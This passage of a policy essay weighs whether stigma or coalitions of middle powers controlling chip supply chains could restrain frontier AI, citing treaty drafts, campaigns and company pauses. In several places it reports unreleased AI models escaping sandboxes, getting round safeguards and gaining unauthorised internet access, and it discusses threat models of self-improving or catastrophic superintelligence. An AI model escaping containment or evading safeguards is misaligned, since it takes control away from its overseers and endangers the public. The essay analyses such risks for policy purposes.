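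Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government under Burnham will also seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, although members of Parliament want stronger oversight at home. If the talks take a long time, Britain could go without binding rules of its own while it waits for the United States. The EU, by contrast, passed its AI Act before it ratified the Council of Europe's convention, so its rules do not depend on whether anyone else joins.

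## Whether stigma could restrain frontier AI

The agreements governments have tried so far would leave companies free to build more capable AI. A stigma might still restrain them if enough people came to see the most dangerous work as shameful. Campaigners would first have to agree on which work that is. They have mostly named building superintelligence and letting AI improve itself without human direction.

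### What campaigners want to ban

The best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. Its signatories want a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. More than 71,000 people have signed. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

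Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the AI industry, according to Maura Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that British lawmakers were also seeking a ban.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A similar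 text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

Nobody could safely test whether a model meets MIRI's definition, so the draft restricts the steps that lead to such a model. States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. People could keep using existing models. The 10^24 limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train.

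Other campaigners focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this process "autonomous" only when AI systems do much of the work of finding, testing and applying each improvement with limited human direction. A company's researchers could bring this about by handing over their work to AI agents bit by bit, without any one program rewriting itself.

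During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, about twenty organisations backed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit AI self-improvement until it can be done safely. They complained that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". That week, more than 27 heads of state and government had called for AI to remain under human control. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute by urging immediate pressure on the companies.

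### How AI compares with the weapons

| Feature | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Thousands a year | Hundreds in 2024, over 1,000 in 2025 | Survivors of two bombings and of tests | None from superintelligence |
| Line between banned and allowed | Clear | Clear, after long argument | Clear | Unclear |
| Value to those who have it | Low or doubtful for many armies | Moderate | Very high | Very high |
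| Substitutes | Many | Many, at a cost | None that nuclear powers accept | Existing and specialised AI |
| Makers | More than 50 states at one time | About 36 states over the years | Nine states | A few companies, nearly all in two countries |
| When the harm comes | Mostly long after use | During use and long after | On use | Possibly before release |

Landmine campaigners could publicise real injuries. Superintelligence has hurt nobody because nobody has built it, so campaigners against it have to rely on near misses, which can frighten people but are much easier to explain away than injuries. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A month later, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI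 While We Still Can* that governments should act without waiting for "another warning shot".

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it had many victims. In 1995 the members of the CCW prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers, and the United States, Russia and China all later accepted the rule. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent. But armies gave up little, since they kept their other lasers and had many other ways to disable a soldier. As Scher and colleagues point out, the rule is also not designed to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident, and a ban on superintelligence would have to do both.

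It is also hard to tell where the line would be. A deminer can recognise an antipersonnel mine, and the cluster munitions ban defines the weapons it covers by the weight, number and features of their submunitions. AI models improve by degrees, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would make one dangerous. A limit on training operations is measurable, but it goes out of date. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^24, the draft's limit, in a little over four years. They therefore also want to restrict research, which outsiders can hardly see.

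AI self-improvement would also be hard to stigmatize. Engineers at AI companies already use models in their research, and the public would struggle to say when that help became shameful.

The stigma against mines held best where mines had little military value, and frontier AI is valuable in almost every field. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Governments want the technology too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, describes countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems. The same model might help find a drug or a flaw in a bank's software, so campaigners can't condemn AI as a whole. The Future of Life Institute introduces its statement by praising the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring.

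Scher and colleagues would still allow existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which could provide many of the benefits of frontier AI. But a developer that accepted these substitutes would lose its chance to build the most capable model, which is what the companies are competing for, much as a nuclear power could not replace its deterrent with better artillery. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that not building powerful AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the argument serves his company's interests, but nuclear-armed governments have made a similar argument for decades.

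The small number of makers is what most favours a stigma against frontier AI. An ordinary workshop can make a landmine, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive specialised chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop.

The timing of the harm makes stigma less promising for AI than for mines. Mines do most of their damage after soldiers lay them, so a stigma against using them could save lives even when armies kept their stockpiles. The United States held mines for decades and rarely used them. Similar restraint might not be enough for superintelligence, because a sufficiently capable model could cause harm while its developer was still training or testing it. The stigma would have to stop companies from building the model, when outsiders probably could not tell that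 they were building it.

### One builder could be enough

A landmine ban prevents injuries roughly in proportion to its membership, so if most armies stop laying mines, most of the injuries stop, even if Myanmar's army continues. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. On that view, stigma would fail even if it persuaded nine out of ten developers.

Even a strong stigma might not stop every developer from trying to build a superintelligence. Suppose ten developers could build one, and stigma leaves each with only a 10% chance of trying. If they decide independently, the chance that none tries is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The same stigma would cut mine-laying by ten similar armies by about 90%. With only three developers, the chance that none tries rises to 73%, so the small number of companies helps a good deal. Real developers watch one another, though.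 They might all hold back together, or one might hurry because the others had stopped.

Scher and colleagues compare an AI agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most people credit with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Disapproval therefore plays only a small part in their plan, which calls for the two governments to lead the agreement, track chips and, if necessary, disrupt projects outside it.

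A stigma that only delayed superintelligence could still be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems.

The argument also depends on how likely a superintelligence is to be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that the risks depend heavily on how carefully developers work, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If that is right, campaigners could direct the stigma at carelessness, and each company that became more careful would reduce the total risk, much as each army that gives up mines reduces the number of injuries. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone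 does their job.

According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but far less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now.

### Builders who warn about their own product

Unlike cluster bomb manufacturers, AI companies have come close to telling the public that their product might kill everyone. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. In September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon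 Musk both responded favourably.

These warnings make it much easier for campaigners to prove that the danger is real. But a company can also gain by warning about its product. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), ABC News asked what the two firms stood to gain by helping to shape the rules. Karpf argues that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and should not be trusted to decide how fast AI development should go.

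The companies also depend on their staff, their investors and, more loosely, the public, all of whom could refuse to cooperate. The events of 2026 give some idea of how much pressure each group can apply.

Public opinion favours the campaigners, but perhaps not firmly. In a US poll released with the October 2025 statement, 64% of respondents thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The figures appear under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). A campaign group publicised the poll, and respondents did not have to give anything up. Japanese support for the nuclear weapons ban was also high, but fell among people who saw a government's arguments against it. The White House and the companies could easily argue that slowing down would let China win.

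Staff may have had more effect. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told employees at a company meeting that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui links this to warnings from former researchers, resignations, and disclosures that AI agents had broken out of test environments. It is impossible to say which mattered most. People who resign over safety can no longer argue for it inside the company, and some who stay may want something different. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a group of Anthropic employees who expect people to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea that humans should surrender their free will to AI.

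### "Not a safe AI company"

The clearest attempt to shame a company came on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". It concludes that the company is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced the statement and its timing in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

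The range of signatories is impressive, but they do not all object to the same thing. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that they include Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and belongs to a movement that wants faster AI development. He is very unlikely to have signed because he wanted a ban on superintelligence. The signatories share a distrust of Anthropic's claim to be the responsible developer, and the text they signed mentions its rivals without naming them. The stigma against landmines was not limited to armies that had promised to be careful. A stigma limited to the AI company that made such a promise could even lead other companies to say less about the dangers.

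Investors were not noticeably deterred. Anthropic's stock market debut later that month broke records, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The shares dipped below their offer price of $83 the next week, but by 30 November they were trading at about $99. European funds that excluded cluster munitions makers gave up a tiny part of the market, whereas a fund that excluded frontier AI would give up one of the largest industries in the world.

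### Whether any company changed course

Two companies have slowed frontier training to a limited extent. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Lotz dates a delay to September, after an internal model got round safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. This may be the same episode. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Anthropic had moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

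The waiting period draws a line that anyone can understand, since a company crosses it by using the model for self-improvement research before the fourteenth day. Only insiders and auditors could check whether a company had done so, though. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

If a company finished a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would add at most about 15% to each cycle, while a 90-day wait would nearly double it. The real delay would be smaller, because the company could keep using the previous model for research during the wait. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had found earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A 15% delay would offset only a small part of that speedup.

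It is hard to credit the November statement with any of these steps. Amodei had called for slower progress two months before it appeared, and wrote that no security incident had caused the delay. OpenAI acted after an actual escape. Both companies admit that slowing down hurts them competitively, but neither has agreed to stop building more capable models. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

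The promises are also as easy to reverse as American landmine policy was. Anthropic could drop its waiting period the next time a competitor gets ahead. Amodei wants the government to require such limits by law, which suggests even he does not expect voluntary restraint to hold. Both companies are American, so campaigners can put pressure on them through newspapers, courts and staff who are free to quit. It would be much harder to put the same pressure on a developer in China.

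### Decades for a norm, perhaps years for AI

The ICBL began in 1992 and had a treaty five years later, which is very quick for arms control. The nuclear ban, by contrast, took effect more than 75 years after Hiroshima. But Obama did not promise to limit American mines until 2014, and the promise did not last. On the landmine timetable, campaigners who started with the October 2025 statement would have a treaty in 2030 and a comparable American promise in 2047.

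Many forecasters expect AI to advance faster than that. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human help but might be able to do so "in the near future".

Others are more doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats autonomous self-improvement as uncertain, because AI still has trouble with long, complex tasks, and warns that useful research assistance does not prove a self-sustaining cycle. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expected AI to change society over decades, only as fast as people and organisations adapt. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at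 every task by 2047. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so the survey may be out of date.

Slower AI development would give a stigma more time to spread, but might also weaken it. With each year that models became more useful without a catastrophe, the warnings would sound less credible, and more businesses and armies would come to rely on the technology.

Norms can form much faster among scientists than among armies. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned him within days, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. As with frontier AI, few people had the skills to copy him, but doing so offered little of the profit or military advantage that frontier AI might.

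A serious accident could also build stigma faster. OpenAI's pause followed an escape by one of its models, and a worse incident with visible victims might turn people against AI as injuries turned them against landmines. Campaigners can't count on such an incident, and MIRI thinks the first accident with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

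## Whether other states could make it costly for the United States and China to stay out

Stigma works only if companies or governments care about disapproval. Trade pressure can work even if they don't, but the Montreal Protocol could use it because the main producers were already members. An AI treaty without the United States and China would lack that advantage, because they control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Other countries' main hope of applying pressure is that both still need foreign machines and materials to make chips.

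### Plans for a coalition of middle powers

In 2025 Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens proposed a treaty for middle powers, meaning countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada that have influence but cannot compete with the United States and China in AI. They thought these countries were drifting into a bad bet, in which each would ally with a superpower and hope to keep its sovereignty after that superpower won the AI race.

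The proposed treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would accept limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft. They would also control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from outsiders. If an outside state's research crossed agreed red lines, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then with broad embargoes and finally with full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the research amounted to an armed attack.

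The threshold protects early members from a superpower's anger until they have some bargaining power, much like the minimum number of ratifications in Barrett's tipping model. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada produce more than a quarter of world output, so they could meet the economic condition alone. But they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so to meet the population condition they would need India, or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia. The treaty therefore could not begin with only a small group of chipmaking countries.

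The self-defence clause is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and a group of states cannot widen that right against an outsider by agreeing among themselves. The outsiders in this case would be the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

Interest in such coalitions grew after June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Judith Dada then proposed in *The Economist* that middle powers pool what they control, including Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips, and Canadian and Norwegian energy (recounted in guywj, *The Future's Not Set*). In December the Dutch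 commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn called for withholding Dutch chipmaking machines from the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced American models (*Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, 2026). If that failed, he wrote, Europe should talk to China.

These later proposals use the same leverage for a nearly opposite purpose. Dada and Boekestijn want more access to American AI, whereas the 2025 plan aimed to prevent the most advanced AI from being built. A government that joined a coalition to get better models would have little reason to stay in one that wanted to stop anyone from building them.

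### What each country controls

The times in this table are rough estimates, because companies rarely disclose how much they hold in stock.

| Lever | Main holder | When a cut-off would begin to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | Netherlands | After a year or more |
| Servicing of existing machines | Netherlands | Within weeks or months |
| Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Germany | Once ASML ran out of parts |
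| Wafers and chemicals | Japan | Within months |
| Manufacture of AI processors | Taiwan | Within weeks or months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within weeks or months |
| Data-centre sites and energy | EU countries, Norway, Canada | After years |
| Access to the European market | EU | At once, but mainly on sales |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that no alternative exists for making the most advanced AI chips. ASML makes about 70 of the machines a year. If it stopped selling them, chipmakers would still have the ones already delivered, so their output would stop growing well before it fell. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would disrupt production sooner,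 because they work alongside the machines and have skills that others can learn only from experience.

China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used older ASML machines to make somewhat less advanced chips, printing several patterns on the same wafer, but this method is expensive and produces more defects. A Chinese laboratory reportedly built an EUV prototype with help from former ASML engineers. Gilli and colleagues doubt that copying the parts would be enough, since China would also need the experience and suppliers to run such machines at a competitive scale.

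Germany has leverage because its companies supply parts for the EUV machines that the Dutch company ASML makes. Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors, and Trumpf makes the lasers. Germany could therefore halt ASML's production, but so could the United States, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source.

The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers. Shin-Etsu, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supply photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers put on wafers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and that a shortage of one can stop production. Photoresists are hard to stockpile because they spoil. But when Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials for South Korea in 2019, factories there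 kept running and South Korea began to make more of the materials itself.

Taiwan has the most leverage but is probably the least free to use it. According to MIRI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all AI processors in only a couple of plants. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese invasion. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so the United States will depend less on the Taiwanese plants as production there grows.

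South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Supply is tight in the wider memory market too. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and that data centres were expected to account for 70% of demand that year. If South Korea cut off exports, Micron could still supply some American customers. China has its own memory makers, but they rely heavily on equipment from the Dutch company ASML, so South Korea and the Netherlands could do much more damage together than separately.

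Energy and data centre sites give other states less leverage. CSIS reports that Europe has more than 3,000 data centres, but that total is a poor measure of how many could train a frontier model. If Norway or Canada refused to host new ones, companies could build them in the United States or the Gulf instead. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted American conditions in return for access to AI technology.

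The EU could act fastest through its market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models under the AI Act and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) credits the EU's size with helping it pass the act despite American opposition. But a company could withhold its best model from Europe and keep training at home. It would lose only its European revenue, and European businesses would immediately lose the model.

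Even a complete halt to new chips would not freeze AI progress, because training keeps getting more efficient. Estimates in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) put the gain at 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so even at the lowest rate, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years. Progress would probably be slower than that, because researchers need chips to test new methods and old chips wear out. Still, the coalition would have to maintain the embargo for years, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before the other side finds new suppliers.

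### How Washington and Beijing could retaliate

The Dutch government has already tested how much influence ASML gives it over the United States. From 2022 the Biden administration pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China some of ASML's older machines. Dylan, a former policy official at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments for *Challenges to Chokepoints*.

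The Dutch agreed in January 2023 but let ASML keep shipping for another year, and China's share of the company's sales doubled to 29%. The United States then extended its own rules to Dutch-made machines that contained any American parts. It could have used a broader rule from the start, which one former official called a "pistol on the table". The former American officials had held back mostly to preserve the alliance, and none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

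Dylan concludes that a country gains leverage from something it supplies only if the other side cannot easily replace it, a cut-off would hurt the other side more, and the country can withstand retaliation. The Dutch supply of ASML machines meets only the first condition. The evidence comes from a few interviews and concerns Dutch resistance to an American request. Making a demand of their own would probably have been harder for the Dutch.

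China met all three conditions with rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It mined 69.2% of the world's supply in 2024, according to the Hungarian institute HIIA, and its export controls in 2025 pushed Washington to compromise on tariffs. Cutting off supplies can therefore change US policy. But Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, unlike China, rely on American troops for their defence.

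Brookings expects that Washington would respond even to a cautious coalition, perhaps with conditions on AI chips and cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors, or pressure through defence ties. This is plausible because, as Bond University notes, the United States recently threatened tariffs against European countries, including the Netherlands, in its dispute over Greenland.

Many of the countries with leverage have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, which had 24 signatories in September 2026. Reporting on the Dutch decision to join, Tom's Hardware warned that members may become less dependent on Beijing but face more oversight from Washington. In a draft letter to partner governments, reported in August, the United States called membership incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It may never have sent the letter,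 but a coalition that withheld chips or machines would fit that description.

Members could promise to respond together to retaliation against any one of them. A similar idea for tariffs, described on interest.co.nz, is modelled on NATO's promise of mutual defence. Such a promise would help only if each government believed the others would accept losses on its behalf.

### If China, the United States or both stayed out

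If the United States joined and China did not, the coalition would control nearly the whole supply of advanced chips. But it would have few new restrictions to threaten, because the United States and its allies have restricted China's access for years. It could still end the servicing of China's existing chipmaking machines. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes an American bill, the MATCH Act, that would force ASML to stop servicing machines in China and selling new ones there. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and it might respond by withholding rare earths from Europe.

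The existing export controls have not kept China from producing models close to the frontier, and they may be more useful in bargaining. Treaty members could let China buy more chips and chipmaking machines if it accepted verified limits on AI development.

If China joined and the United States stayed out, the coalition would gain China's rare earths, which have already proved effective as leverage over Washington. But Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to side with China against the country that helps to defend them, and Taiwan would have to side with a government that claims its territory. They would also lose their best customer. ASML's chief executive says that the United States buys 80% of advanced chips (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*).

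*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated how countries and companies would align over the American chip controls of 2022, with AI models playing 13 governments, companies and other groups. None of the 77 coalitions they formed included members from both the American and Chinese sides, and the undecided countries joined the Western group. Language models imitating governments are weak evidence, but real governments have so far behaved in much the same way. China launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan is unusual in having joined both that organisation and Pax Silica.

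If both stayed out, the members would have to cut off their two largest partners in AI at once and face retaliation from each. The 2025 plan suggests that the rivalry might eventually help, because either superpower could isolate the other by joining, so both might prefer to join before being left alone. But the rivalry also gives each a reason to lure members away with chips, models or military protection, and either could do so long before the coalition was strong enough to threaten anyone.

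The plan acknowledges that it could fail if American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was only a few years away and would give them a decisive advantage. They might then put up with even complete economic isolation.

### What members could offer

The Montreal Protocol's rich members could pay poorer countries to join, but middle powers have little money or technology to offer that the United States and China lack. MIRI suggests offering new members technical help and access to shared computing, but it assumes in its draft that the United States and China would be among the founders, so these benefits are aimed at smaller countries. Security guarantees would not attract the United States either, because it already provides them to most of the likely members.

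Joint safety research would be easier to agree on. But if the members published their results, outsiders could use them without joining, and if they kept the results secret, outside developers would go on building AI without using them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption that pausing work on superintelligence must go against a state's own interest. Each superpower probably most wants confidence that the other has stopped, and middle powers could provide some of it. Barnett argues that tracking newly made chips would be much easier than finding chips already sold, because few factories make them. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could record where chipmaking machines, processors and memory go and share the records with both governments. This would provoke Washington less than an embargo, and the records would be useful even if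 neither superpower joined at first.

Forethought proposes almost the opposite of a treaty. Middle powers would help the United States beat China and ask for influence and protection in return. A country might well get more from Washington this way, but it would be helping one side race faster.

### What could leak out of the treaty

Under Kyoto, some emissions moved to countries without targets. Less AI development could move this way, because countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth of frontier computing power. Researchers are a bigger concern. MIRI warns that even a few moving to an outside country could speed up that country's work considerably. MIRI's draft agreement would make it illegal for members' citizens to assist banned research anywhere.

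Members' companies could also lose customers to companies outside the treaty, which could charge less because they would not have to pay to follow its safety rules. The members could ban imports of outsiders' AI services, much as the Montreal Protocol's members banned imports of CFCs, but they would struggle to enforce the ban against models that anyone can download. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of just a few.

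### Whether the treaty would only weaken its members

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, criticises campaigners for treating middle powers as a way to influence American AI development, and wants them to focus on those countries' own interests. A treaty could leave its members worse off by angering Washington, holding back their own developers and making them give up the best models, while American and Chinese companies carried on. Just Security also says that middle powers have little control over the most extreme risk, although it thinks the world will ultimately need a treaty.

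Supporters reply that these countries are already exposed, as the suspension of Anthropic's models showed, and that members would have to do little under the 2025 plan until enough countries had joined. They can also point out that countries with hardly any frontier developers have little to lose by restricting them. That is a fair point about development, but the same countries would lose a great deal if they lost access to American models and chips.

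The usual alternative is for middle powers to build frontier models together, which by one estimate would cost about $500 billion over four years. guywj argues that the United States could break up that project by making separate deals with its members, just as it could break up a coalition based on supplies. That is a good reply to people who prefer joint models, but it gives no reason to think either coalition would hold.

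The first version of the 2025 plan did not deal with American pressure on individual members. Its authors have acknowledged this and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join, and five countries have just left the landmine ban because they feared for their security.

Middle powers could still strengthen their position before deciding on a treaty. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argues that a place in the supply chain is useful in almost every plausible future, and most useful in those where AI threatens these countries most. Stockpiling chips and finding other suppliers would also help them withstand retaliation, which the Netherlands could not do. But these preparations take years, and Barnett warns that limits on AI will become harder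 to enforce the longer governments wait.
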